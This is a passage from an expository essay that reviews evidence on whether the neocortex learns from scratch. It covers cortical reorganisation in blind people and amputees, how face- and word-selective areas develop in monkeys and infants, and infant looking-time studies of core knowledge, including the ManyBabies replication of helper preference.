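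Processing language would be a much larger change for V1 than processing visual signals was for A1. Touch, sound and vision all involve patterns that vary over space or time, so the early stages of processing them could be similar, but understanding a sentence has little in common with detecting edges. If V1 did contribute to understanding language, that would be good evidence for the general-purpose ability described at the start, and it would be hard to explain as the strengthening of a weak sensory input.

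Makin and Krakauer do not think researchers have shown this. Magnetic pulses can affect areas beyond the one under the coil, so researchers can't tell exactly which tissue caused an error. They also consider the scanning experiments on language, number and memory too confounded to be decisive. A language task differs from a control task in many ways besides language, and visual cortex could be responding to any of them. These objections leave open whether V1 processes language in blind people.

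Blindness affects higher visual areas more consistently than V1. This is a problem for a strong version of pluripotency, since many of these areas seem to respond to touch and sound in sighted people too.

### Areas that keep their task

Several higher visual areas do the same job in blind people as in sighted people, using a different sense. One area that responds selectively to pictures of bodies also becomes active when people born blind recognise body parts by touch. In both blind and sighted volunteers, it responded more strongly when they felt moulds of hands than when they felt moulds of inanimate objects.

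The same area can also learn to respond to signals from a sensory substitution device, which converts information from one sense into signals for another. Here the device conveyed the outlines of bodies through sound. After long and intensive training, the body area responded to these outlines in people born blind. They could not have acquired these responses from ordinary visual experience, and the area certainly did not evolve to process the device's code.

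Other areas behave similarly. The middle temporal complex, which responds to moving images, also carries information from touch and sound in sighted people. An area that responds to written words became active in sighted people who had learned to read Braille by touch. In the lower part of the visual cortex, the similarities between responses to different categories of natural objects followed a similar pattern in blind people listening and sighted people looking. Researchers could also distinguish the categories, though less well, using sighted people's responses to sounds.

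Makin and Krakauer use these results to argue that a region's function is predetermined and that blindness changes only which sense supplies its input. The findings count against the idea that any area left without input can take on any task. They are weaker evidence against a general learning algorithm, because an area's connections could keep its task constant. If an area receives information about shape from several senses and sends its output to areas that control social behaviour or movement, a general learning algorithm there might learn to represent bodies whether the information came from the eyes or the fingers. Evolution would then have specified the connections, as Byrnes's hypothesis allows, but not what a body looks or feels like.

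An area with a built-in template for bodies would produce much the same scans. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to know what an area does before it has had much experience of what it usually responds to. This is why reports of face responses in blind people have attracted so much interest.

Some children born with dense cataracts had them removed when they were as old as 12. They could see something immediately and were even susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines in the background make two lines of equal length look different. If other functions had completely taken over their visual cortex, the operation should have been of little use at first.

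Dense cataracts may let some light through, so these children could have had enough visual input to develop their visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer respond to this objection by citing a study of fish in which working visual circuits developed without any neural activity. The study shows how much genes can specify, but fish have no neocortex, so it cannot show what happened in the children.

### How a stronger response can look like a takeover

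Makin and Krakauer's main alternative to reorganisation is that an area already receives the supposedly new input but responds to it only weakly. When the dominant input disappears, the weak one becomes stronger or simply easier to detect.

In the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. When they reopened it, the kittens saw poorly with that eye, and nearly all the neurons they tested in V1 responded only to the other one. Closing an eye in adult cats had much less effect. Most neurons in a normal cat's V1 respond to both eyes to some degree, so the open eye did not need a new pathway, although textbooks often describe it as taking over territory from the closed eye. Researchers later followed individual neurons in mouse V1 and found that they shifted towards the open eye while the other was closed, then returned to their original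 preferences after it reopened.

An experiment on mice tested the same idea after brain damage. Researchers destroyed the barrel for one whisker in the touch cortex and monitored cells in the neighbouring barrels. No additional cells started responding to that whisker. The neighbouring cells that already responded to it began to respond more strongly, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers and so forced the mouse to rely on it.

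Sometimes nothing in the cortex has changed except the way that researchers draw the map. Many maps of the hand assign each patch of cortex to whichever finger produces the largest response there. Here is a made-up patch whose strongest response is to the index finger:

| | Response to thumb | Response to index finger | Response to middle finger | Label on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before numbing | 2 | 10 | 4 | Index finger |
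| Index finger numbed | 2 | 0 | 4 | Middle finger |

The middle finger's response is 4 in both rows, even though it seems to have taken over the patch. Researchers found the same effect in people when they temporarily numbed an index finger with an injection. On the new map, the thumb and middle finger had spread into the index finger's territory. But the researchers got a statistically identical map when they left the index finger out of their analysis of the scans from before the injection. They found no real increase in the response to the neighbouring fingers over that short period.

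This analysis can't explain every change in a map. In experiments on adult monkeys, Merzenich and colleagues amputated a finger or cut a nerve that serves the palm, and touching nearby skin then activated the cortex that had lost its input. Much of the change was immediate, which is too fast for new fibres to grow. Over the following months, however, the responses became more precise, and neighbouring neurons again responded to neighbouring patches of skin. The connections may have existed from the beginning, but the adult cortex adjusted them into an orderly map, as a learning algorithm could.

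More cortex does not seem to give the remaining skin a better sense of touch. People who have lost a finger do not have finer touch in the neighbouring fingers. Better touch can also develop without an unusual map. Three people born without eyes had more sensitive fingertips than most sighted people, but detailed scans showed normal finger maps in their touch cortex. In another study, blind people were initially better at recognising patterns by touch, but sighted people caught up after a few days of practice. The blind participants' advantage may therefore come from experience, which need not visibly change the map.

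### Hands, faces and lost arms

The effects of losing a whole arm are harder to explain by latent inputs. In adult monkeys that had lost all sensation from an arm, neurons in the hand region came to respond to touch on the lips and jaw. The hand and face regions are neighbours in the cortex, but few fibres cross the border between them, and their signals travel through separate pathways in the brainstem. The responses to the face also formed an orderly map. The hand region therefore seems to have received input from a new source.

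It is much less clear whether the hand region has learned a new kind of computation. The hand and face regions belong to the same touch area and normally process signals from different parts of the body in similar ways. An orderly map of the jaw in the hand region is good evidence that adult cortex can respond to a different part of the skin, but it does not show whether the region could learn to process visual signals or plan a movement.

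Work on people suggests that the original map survives. In 2025, Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues reported that maps of the body remained stable in three people scanned before and after each had an arm amputated. Comparing each person with their own earlier scans avoids a weakness of most studies of amputees, which have to compare them with people who have two arms. The sample is small, though, and because Makin also co-wrote the 2023 critique, the study is not fully independent support for it.

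Someone who used a hand for decades before losing it could retain a stable map of it whether the map was originally learned from scratch or inherited. An artificial network also keeps its trained weights if its input stops and nothing further changes them. Studies of amputees are therefore weaker evidence about how the map arose than experiments in newborn animals.

### A new function, or the same function on new signals

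Makin and Krakauer conclude that cortex is never pluripotent, even early in life. For blind adults and amputees, they make a good case that researchers have often mistaken a stronger response for a new function. But some changes meet their third condition, that a change must matter for behaviour. Deaf cats came to depend on an auditory area to locate objects by sight, and without A1, rewired ferrets lost most of their response to light in one part of the visual field.

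Their second condition is the one that matters for cortical uniformity, but "computation" is ambiguous. It can mean what an area has learned to detect, such as an edge or a musical note, or the procedure by which the area learned to detect it. Rewired A1 acquired new detectors, but nothing suggests that it acquired a new learning procedure, and someone who believes in one cortical algorithm would not expect it to. Makin and Krakauer's explanation that sensory areas can process any suitable input in a similar way is therefore a reason to reject fixed visual and auditory modules, at least at the first stages of processing.

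The ferret results support this conclusion only for two similar areas. Both are primary sensory areas that have a well-developed layer 4 and receive an orderly map from the thalamus. Makin and Krakauer ask whether the experiment would have worked if the visual signals had gone to prefrontal cortex. A positive result there would be much stronger evidence for one algorithm throughout the neocortex. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because prefrontal cortex might run a different algorithm or might just lack the connections needed to use signals from the eye.

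## Where face areas and other category-selective areas come from

Adults have patches of visual cortex that respond more to one category, such as faces, places, bodies or written words, than to others. These patches lie several processing stages beyond V1, in roughly the same locations in nearly everyone. They respond to things far more specific than the edges that rewired ferrets learned to detect. If evolution has stored knowledge of the world anywhere in the neocortex, face areas are among the most likely locations.

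### How researchers find a face area

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood supply that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each a few millimetres across or less. A volunteer looks at a series of faces, then a series of objects, and so on. Researchers estimate how strongly each voxel responds to each category and subtract one from the other:

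face selectivity = response to faces − response to objects

Researchers mark a face area where many neighbouring voxels show a reliably stronger response to faces than to other objects. The best known in humans is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe. Macaques have four or five smaller "face patches" along a deep groove in the side of the temporal lobe. Researchers use the same method to find the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes.

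Whether a brain area looks face-selective depends on what faces are compared with. A voxel that responds with a strength of 3 to faces, 3 to round objects and 1 to landscapes looks face-selective if researchers compare faces with landscapes, but not if they compare faces with round objects. Much of the disagreement over whether infants have face-selective areas stems from differences in this comparison.

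These areas are in consistent locations across people, and damage to them impairs face recognition. Both facts suggest an innate origin. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) argued that genes influence the face recognition system and that newborns can already tell faces apart. But shared experience could also explain the consistent locations, since nearly every baby sees faces from the first day, usually close up and near the centre of vision.

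Adult scans can't distinguish these possibilities, because each area has several preferences at once. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, point out that face areas also prefer curved shapes, warm colours, living things and the centre of the visual field. Place areas prefer straight edges, inanimate things and the periphery. Any one of these preferences could have developed first and led to the others.

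### A template, a map or a set of connections

One explanation is that genes build a face template, a circuit that detects faces before the animal has seen any. A weaker version is that genes build only a slight bias towards faces, which experience has to strengthen or at least maintain.

Arcaro and Livingstone argue that no template is needed. They start from the retinotopic map, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. Newborn macaques have such maps throughout the visual system, including the regions where face patches will later appear. Their account has four steps:

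1. Neurons that respond to the centre of the visual field each cover a small region, so they favour small features. Many also respond best to short lines, because a longer line runs into zones at either end that suppress the neuron. This makes them prefer curves to long straight edges.
2. Infants look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly fall on the centre of the visual field. Scenes fill the periphery.
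3. Activity strengthens the synapses that respond to whatever appears most often in each part of the map.
4. Nearby neurons excite one another and compete for inputs, so neurons with similar preferences end up in clusters.

Face areas would then form in the same place in everyone because people share the same map and the same habit of looking at faces.

A third explanation, mentioned above for the body area, is that long-range connections determine what a patch learns. A future face area might exchange signals with regions that deal with people and emotions, and a future place area with regions involved in navigation. Unlike the map explanation, this one doesn't require the information to arrive through the eyes.

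Only the template explanation conflicts directly with learning from scratch, because Byrnes's account allows evolution to specify maps and connections. The second and third explanations overlap, because a retinotopic map is a pattern of connections.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Macaques are not born with face patches that fMRI can detect. The patches emerge gradually over the first five or six months, which leaves time for learning. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested whether that learning requires seeing faces. They wore welders' masks while hand-raising three macaques, and compared these with four macaques that lived among other monkeys. The hand-raised monkeys had toys, furry surrogate mothers and several play sessions a day, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. They saw faces only as a small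 part of the test sessions, which began with looking tests after 90 days and took up at most two hours a week.

| | Four control monkeys | Three face-deprived monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Face patches | Strong and stable by 200 days | Weak, variable or absent |
| Repeatability of face-selective pattern between scans (correlation) | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Repeatability of hand-selective pattern (correlation) | 0.26 | 0.65 |
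| Average number of hand-selective voxels | 202 | 311 |
| Patches for bodies and scenes | Present | Present, in similar places |
| Map of the visual field | Normal | Normal |
| Looked longer at | Faces (all four) | Hands (all three) |

The correlations exclude voxels that preferred objects, which could make two scans look alike even if neither contained face-selective tissue. The correlation of 0.02 therefore means that the few face-selective voxels in the deprived monkeys appeared in different places from scan to scan.

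The deprived monkeys' temporal cortex otherwise worked well, and it did respond to faces, though less than to hands or objects. Hands do not seem to have taken over the usual location of the face patches, since the strongest hand responses lay deeper in the groove, where control monkeys also have their hand patches.

These results are strong evidence against a face template that develops without visual experience, but weaker evidence against one that needs experience to survive. Deprivation can weaken initial connections, as closing a kitten's eye does. The three monkeys were between 151 and 225 days old at their first scans with faces, so an early face bias could have disappeared by then. Arcaro and colleagues allow for this possibility, concluding that experience is necessary for the "formation, or maintenance" of face patches. But they reply that nobody has found category-selective patches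 at birth, and that a bias this dependent on experience is hard to tell apart from learning.

Researchers have recorded face-selective neurons in macaques only five and a half weeks old, months before fMRI detects any patches. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest that these neurons may respond to simple combinations of shapes, and artificial networks with random weights can also contain units that respond to faces. The recordings still show that face-selective cells can be present when fMRI detects no patches.

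### What later experience can repair

If the deprived monkeys had only lacked practice, ordinary life among other monkeys should have made up for it. Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested three such monkeys, one each at two, three and five years after they began seeing faces. The monkeys tested at two and three years still preferred to look at hands. The one tested at five years no longer did, but with only one monkey at each interval, we can't tell whether the extra years made the difference.

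None of the three had normal face-selective neurons. Many of their neurons responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers could not tell from the neurons' activity which of 18 monkeys was in a picture, or whether its expression was neutral or threatening, though they could do both in normally raised monkeys. In a later abstract, Sharma and coworkers put more emphasis on recovery, reporting that deprived monkeys do acquire some neural selectivity for faces and start to look at them, but with lasting deficits.

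A man known as M. M. lost his sight at three and regained it in one eye at 46. *A Lack of Experience-Dependent Plasticity After More Than a Decade of Recovered Sight* reports that more than ten years later he was still poor at recognising faces and objects, and that his visual cortex had little or no normal organisation by category (the categories studied included bodies and scenes). He had seen faces for three years before going blind, so either category-selective areas need more than three years of vision to become permanent or they deteriorate without use.

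A learning algorithm could produce these lasting deficits if its learning rate fell with age, and Byrnes would count that decline as an inherited hyperparameter. An innate template that early experience has to confirm would also produce them.

### Looking at faces before learning about them

The map explanation requires infants to look at faces, and it is not obvious why they would start. Arcaro and colleagues believe monkeys learn to look at faces because faces come with food, movement and attention. Their control monkeys preferred faces well before developing face patches, while the deprived monkeys preferred hands, presumably because hands were the most interesting things they saw.

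Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, reported nearly the opposite. He raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face. When he first showed them photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of both kinds apart. He then let them see only human or only monkey faces for a month, and they soon became selectively good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen.

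Arcaro and colleagues dispute this reading of Sugita's data. They say that his deprived monkeys looked at faces more than objects on average, but that the difference was statistically significant only in his control animals. They make the same objection to the claim that the deprived monkeys could tell faces apart. If Arcaro and colleagues are right, the study provides little support for an innate preference, though a non-significant difference doesn't show that there was no preference.

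The two experiments also tested different preferences. Sugita compared faces with objects, whereas Arcaro and colleagues based their main analysis on 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. A monkey could prefer hands to faces and still prefer faces to objects. Sugita also used Japanese macaques, whereas Arcaro's team used rhesus macaques.

Age may matter more than either of these differences. Arcaro's team did not show the deprived monkeys any faces before they were 90 days old, to preserve the deprivation. According to *Face processing in animal models*, studies of three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces support the idea that there is a coarse early representation of faces, which experience quickly refines. A preference for faces present at three weeks could have faded or been replaced by a preference for hands by 90 days.

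Something similar happens in human infants. Newborns turn their eyes and heads further to follow a simple face-like pattern, such as three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, than to follow a scrambled one. By five or six weeks they no longer prefer this pattern to its upside-down version. By 12 weeks, but not at six, they prefer drawings of faces with normal contrast to negatives.

Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed in 1991 that two systems produce this sequence. A subcortical circuit makes newborns turn towards anything arranged roughly like a face, and the cortex learns about real faces from what they then see. The early preference fades as the cortex takes control of looking. The subcortical circuit resembles the brainstem of Byrnes's imaginary bird, which can recognise a good song without being able to produce it. A crude detector outside the cortex could ensure that a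 general learner inside it gets plenty of practice with faces.

Buiatti and colleagues (2019) challenged the idea that the newborn preference is entirely subcortical. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies a few days old and found a stronger cortical response to upright face-like patterns than to inverted or scrambled ones. The cortex is therefore involved earlier than Johnson and Morton supposed, but the recordings don't show that it controls where the baby looks. They also don't show that the cortex has a face template, because newborns may prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half. A few days of seeing faces might also have affected the response.

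### What scans of babies can and cannot show

Human infants have organised responses to visual categories within months of birth. In *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, Deen, Richardson and colleagues (2017) scanned babies aged four to six months while they were awake and watching. They report regions that responded more strongly to faces or scenes, arranged much as in adults, although the detailed responses across several categories differed from those of adults.

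Arcaro and Livingstone think these early preferences may come from simpler differences between the films that infants watched. Faces are rounder than scenes and move in a different part of the visual field. In macaques as young as one month, the future face regions respond more to faces than to scenes, but they respond just as strongly to objects as to faces until later. Kosakowski and colleagues (2022) scanned infants between two and nine months old while showing them faces, bodies, objects and scenes, and found selective responses to faces, bodies and scenes where adults have them. Differences between faces and scenes alone are a harder way to explain these results, but even the youngest infants had been looking at people for weeks, so experience could have contributed.

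In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested far more babies at a single early age. They scanned 130 infants at about two months and got enough usable data from 101. They deliberately left out faces and showed 12 other categories, including cats, trees, food and shopping trolleys, with three pictures of each.

Each picture produces a pattern of stronger and weaker responses across many voxels. The team measured how similar these patterns were for every pair of pictures, rather than looking for a cat area or a tree area. If two cats produce more similar patterns than a cat and a tree do, the region contains information about the category even if none of its voxels responds only to cats. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* draws the same distinction between clustered responses, which make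 up a face area, and distributed ones.

The lower visual cortex of two-month-olds already distinguished categories, even after the researchers controlled for the pictures' size, colour, elongation and compactness. It also separated living from non-living things, though weakly. The correlation with a perfect living/non-living division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. At all three ages, rubber ducks fell among the animals, which suggests that the division depends more on how things look than on knowing what is alive.

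Surprisingly, an object-selective region on the side of the brain showed no category structure at two or nine months, even though it comes earlier in the processing sequence. The scanner's signal there was about as good as in early visual cortex, so O'Doherty and colleagues think the region really was immature. This counts against any theory in which each stage has to mature before the next can begin.

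The babies' response patterns were closer to those of an artificial network trained on photographs than to those of the same network before training, whether or not the training used labels. A learner could therefore extract features like those in infant cortex from images, but this doesn't prove that the babies learned them. O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that two months of blurred vision can explain everything, and suggest that evolution has given the cortex some readiness to distinguish categories in general. But two months is a lot of experience for a fast learner, and nobody has yet shown what the same regions do on the first day of life.

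### Faces known by touch or sound

The strongest evidence that visual experience alone does not explain these areas comes from people blind from birth. Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) found that the fusiform region in blind people responded preferentially to models of faces explored by touch. Van den Hurk and colleagues (2017) found that sounds associated with faces and other categories produced category-specific responses in the visual cortex of blind people, in locations similar to those of the visual responses in sighted people.

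Sensory substitution gives a similar result. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained adults born blind to recognise faces from images that a device had converted into sound. The fusiform gyrus and other regions that normally respond to faces responded more to the trained faces than to other categories presented in the same way. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, taught participants to distinguish simplified faces from houses and other shapes by sound, and the left fusiform face area again responded more to faces.

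These experiments show that an area can come to prefer faces without visual experience, which is a problem for the simplest form of the map explanation. They do not show that this preference is innate, because blind adults have spent decades among people, have felt at least one face and know what faces are for. The participants in the sound experiments also received training with the device.

Arcaro and Livingstone reply that retinotopic organisation persists in people born blind. They propose that the maps for vision, touch and hearing may line up with one another, so that the region for central vision connects with other regions specialised for fine detail. Signals from the fingertips could then reach the area that would have processed faces seen in central vision. They call parts of this proposal speculative. Such alignment could explain why touch activates the area, but not why faces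 activate it more than chairs do, since blind volunteers explore models of both with the same fingertips.

Long-range connections fill this gap more naturally. If the area exchanges signals with regions that process social information, those regions could help it learn about faces from touch, or they could just activate it whenever the person thinks about a face. The second possibility is a real concern. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the names of places activated tissue overlapping the usual place area in both blind and sighted people, with the strongest response slightly further forward. A spoken word contains no information about the layout of a room, so at least some of these responses must reflect the word's meaning. The sound-encoded faces are less open to this concern, because the listener has to work out the shape before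 knowing that it is a face.

### Reading as a control case

Writing is only a few thousand years old, and until recently most people could not read, so a brain area specifically for reading cannot have evolved. But literate adults have a small region in the left fusiform gyrus that responds selectively to written words. It lies in a similar place in different people, and damage to it impairs reading. The same kinds of findings seemed to favour an innate face area, but since they also hold for the word area, they can't be enough to establish that an area is innate.

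Experience determines what the word area responds to. Adults who cannot read lack this specialisation. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* describes a study in which the region responded more strongly to Hebrew words in people who could read Hebrew than in people who could not. Monkeys trained early in life to recognise letters and numbers develop patches for them in consistent places, but monkeys trained later do not. Adults who played a lot of Pokémon as children have patches that respond to its characters.

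We still need to explain why the word area forms where it does. Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at about five, before they could read, and again at about eight. At five, the future word area did not yet prefer words, but its pattern of long-range connections, traced by measuring how water diffuses along nerve fibres, already differed from that of its neighbours. Saygin and colleagues could use each child's connections at five to predict where the word area would appear at eight.

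Those connections did not evolve for reading, so a patch of cortex can have the right wiring for a task without any inherited knowledge of it. The result also fits the map explanation, because people read with the centre of their vision and letters are small. The prediction is also only a correlation, since nobody can reroute a child's nerve fibres to see whether the word area moves. The rewired ferrets provide causal evidence only for an early sensory area.

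The example of words removes the need to assume an innate template for faces, but it doesn't rule one out, since faces have mattered to primates for millions of years. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, which compares blind and sighted people, also describes how early preferences for central or peripheral vision, curvature, and fine or coarse detail could guide experience with any category towards particular parts of the cortex.

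### Where the findings still clash

No single explanation fits all the evidence. If face patches came from a template that needs no experience, the deprived monkeys should have had them. Looking habits acting on a visual map cannot explain why the same region responds more to faces in people blind from birth. Connections alone cannot explain selectivity either. The deprived monkeys lacked face patches despite having normal visual maps and no known fault in their long-range wiring, and the children's future word areas did not respond selectively to words until the children could read.

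A combination of innate structure and learning explains face areas much better. Inherited maps and long-range connections could determine which patch of cortex is best placed to learn about faces, and that patch could then learn from experience through any available sense. A crude preference for faces in brain areas outside the cortex, or a few simple biases in early vision, would ensure that faces are among the first things the patch learns. This account is compatible with every patch using the same learning algorithm, but it would work equally well if the algorithms differed somewhat between patches.

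The results from the monkeys and the blind volunteers are the hardest to reconcile, because neither group saw faces while growing up but only the volunteers have a face area. Competition between inputs might explain the difference. The monkeys' temporal cortex had months of hands, bodies and objects to learn from, whereas a blind person's fusiform gyrus receives no visual input, so weaker signals about faces could prevail there. The volunteers had also spent their lives around other people, and researchers tested them by touch or sound but tested the monkeys only with pictures.

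Scanning face-deprived monkeys in their first few weeks, while they view faces and equally round objects, would show whether they lose an early face bias or never have one. The scans would expose the monkeys to some faces and so weaken the deprivation, which is why Arcaro's team waited. Sugita's experiment needs to be repeated with enough monkeys to settle the statistical dispute and with hands among the comparison pictures.

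## What looking-time experiments say infants know

A scan can show that a baby's cortex responds differently to cats and trees, but not that the baby knows anything about either. Psychologists who think infants have innate knowledge rely mostly on behaviour, especially how long babies look at simple events.

### Six systems of core knowledge

The best-known theory of this kind comes from Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard. In her 2022 book *What Babies Know*, she proposes six systems of "core knowledge".

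| System | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Objects | Bodies that hold together, move along continuous paths and affect one another on contact |
| Places | The distances and directions of surfaces, used for navigation |
| Number | Roughly how many things are in a set |
| Forms | The shapes of things |
| Agents | Beings that act to achieve goals |
| Social beings | Beings that engage with one another and with the infant |

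Spelke calls a system "core" if it appears early in infancy, deals with one kind of thing, works automatically and unconsciously, and keeps working throughout life. Each system has characteristic limits. The number system is only approximate, for example, so adults who have no time to count easily confuse 20 dots with 22 but not with 40. When infants, adults and other animals show the same kind of limit, she takes this as evidence that they share a system.

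She uses "innate" to mean that a system already works when an infant first encounters the things it represents. She doesn't claim that babies have conscious beliefs about objects or a concept of exactly seven. In her view, core knowledge lies between perception and belief, and children later combine its contents into new concepts, largely by learning language. Susan Carey, who accepts much of the theory, thinks some of these early representations are already concepts.

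The theory would contradict Byrnes's hypothesis if any of these systems were in the neocortex and gave useful output before learning. But the definition of core knowledge doesn't specify where in the brain the systems are.

### From longer looking to surprise

In a typical experiment, a baby sits on a caregiver's lap and watches an event. Each trial ends when the baby looks away for a couple of seconds. The experimenter repeats the event until the baby loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. The criterion is often a fall in looking time to half its original level, so a baby who looked for 60 seconds in total over the first three trials would meet it by looking for 30 seconds or less over three later ones.

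The baby then sees two test events. If babies reliably look longer at one, they can tell the two apart. If that event is physically impossible, researchers who study core knowledge often also infer that the babies expected something else and were surprised.

That second step is much less secure. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review a decade of work by ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. They note that longer looking could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely distinguish these. Infants may also look longer at either familiar things or new ones, and researchers don't fully understand what makes them switch.

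### A screen that turns through a box

Jean Piaget had concluded that babies younger than about eight months don't understand that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for a toy under a cloth. In 1987 Renée Baillargeon published a test that required no searching. Babies aged three and a half or four and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. After they had habituated, she placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen turned the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished.

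The four-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer at the impossible event, as did the younger babies who had habituated quickly. Babies might have looked longer at one of the two movements for several simpler reasons, so Baillargeon also ran control experiments without a box.

| What babies look at longer | Prediction with a box | Prediction without a box |
|---|---|---|
| Events that break an expectation | Full turn | No preference for the full turn |
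| New movements | Short turn | Short turn |
| Familiar movements | Full turn | Full turn |
| Larger movements | Full turn | Full turn |

Babies in the control experiments did not reliably prefer the full turn, so her results fit only the first explanation. But Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) reported that babies who had not first habituated to the screen looked longer at the full turn even without a box, which suggests that babies simply like more movement. Other critics have argued that some babies are not fully habituated when the test begins and still prefer what is familiar.

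Defenders of Baillargeon's interpretation can reply that many other experiments, with different hidden objects and different movements, also found that infants looked longer at impossible events. A critic would need either one simple explanation that covers all of these results or a separate one for each.

Even if Baillargeon is right about what the babies expected, they had months before the experiment to learn it by watching people walk behind furniture and toys disappear under blankets. Artificial networks can learn some similar expectations from video alone.

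Tests of newborns give a less clear picture of what infants know about objects. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block that hid its middle. The babies later looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had assumed that the visible ends were parts of a single rod. When Slater and colleagues repeated the test with newborns in 1990, the babies looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen only two pieces. Valenza and colleagues (2006) got the four-month-olds' result in newborns by using flickering, stepwise movement, which may suit a newborn's vision better. The 1990 result could therefore reflect poor eyesight, and the difference between the two newborn studies shows how much the conclusion can depend on the display.

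### Number at six months and at two days

Xu and Spelke (2000) tested whether six-month-olds notice number when they can't rely on how much of the display the dots fill. One group of 16 babies habituated to pictures of either 8 or 16 dots, whose sizes and positions varied, and then saw new pictures of both numbers. They looked longer at the number that was new. A second group of 16 babies did not distinguish 8 dots from 12. The ratio of the two numbers therefore seems to matter, as it does for adults who estimate without counting.

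By six months, infants have had plenty of time to learn. Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) tested newborns who were about two days old on average, with 16 in each experiment. *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (Blumberg and Adolph, 2023) describes one of the comparisons. Babies heard sequences of 4 or 12 repeated syllables, then saw pictures of 4 or 12 objects. They looked longer when the number of objects matched the number of syllables. Newborns also matched 6 and 18, but did not reliably match 4 and 8, which differ by a smaller ratio.

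The newborns could not have matched the syllables to the objects by appearance, because the syllables were sounds and the objects were pictures. They had also had only two days since birth to learn the connection, although a fetus hears sounds in the womb.

The newborns looked longer at the picture that matched the sound, whereas the six-month-olds looked longer at the number that differed from the one they had been habituated to. Researchers can explain both results, since matching a sound to a picture is a different task from noticing a change after habituation. But if longer looking at either a match or a mismatch can count as success, a single small study is too easy to interpret as positive. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating in advance which result they expect.

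Number is also difficult to isolate from the properties that change with it. Twelve objects cover three times the area of 4 objects of the same size, and if the total area is kept the same, each of the 12 must be smaller. Xu and Spelke varied some of these properties during habituation and others during the test, so that no single one could easily explain the result, but a baby might still respond to a combination of them.

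Finally, the samples are tiny. An experiment with 16 babies can reliably detect only a strong effect, and journals have tended to publish the studies that found one, so the published effects may be larger than the true ones.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

Some of the most influential infant research examines how babies judge other agents. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. When the infants could reach for one of the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Later work extended the finding to three-month-olds by measuring looking instead of reaching. Hamlin later argued for an "innate moral core".

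Critics noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after receiving help, and suggested that infants simply prefer whichever character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by pitting bouncing against social information. She concluded that infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, which makes it clearer what it is trying to do.

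Other laboratories struggled to reproduce the preference at all. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, received detailed advice from Hamlin and showed infants animated videos of the hill. Of the 32 infants, aged 14 to 16 months, 16 reached for the helper.

The fourth ManyBabies project was a much larger test. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) preregistered their plan, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 in the analysis. In the social version, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither result differed reliably from chance.

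The social version had about 300 infants, so the margin of error is roughly six percentage points, and the true share of infants who would choose the helper in these conditions is probably between 44% and 55%. In the 2007 study, 93% chose the helper. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later or does not exist.

All 37 laboratories used the same method, so a different method might still reveal a preference for helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked longer at helpers in a scene with a ball. It suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, and that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene. McMillan and colleagues add that the pandemic may have affected the results in an unknown way.

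The failure to replicate is a serious problem for the claim that infants judge others morally, but it doesn't affect the evidence about objects, places, forms or number. It barely weakens the case for the agent system either, because a baby could understand that the climber wants to reach the top without caring who helps.

Large replications of infant studies have had mixed results. The first ManyBabies project, in 67 laboratories, confirmed that babies prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that many adults use with them. The next three, including the helper study, produced null results or effects opposite to those predicted. It is unclear whether the classic object and number results would hold up in a test of this size.

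### Which part of the brain moves the eyes?

A baby can show knowledge only by moving, even if the movement is just a glance. Blumberg and Adolph argue that in newborns the brainstem produces these movements and the cortex can't yet control them. If so, either the brainstem can recognise things like number, or the movements are not a reliable sign of such knowledge.

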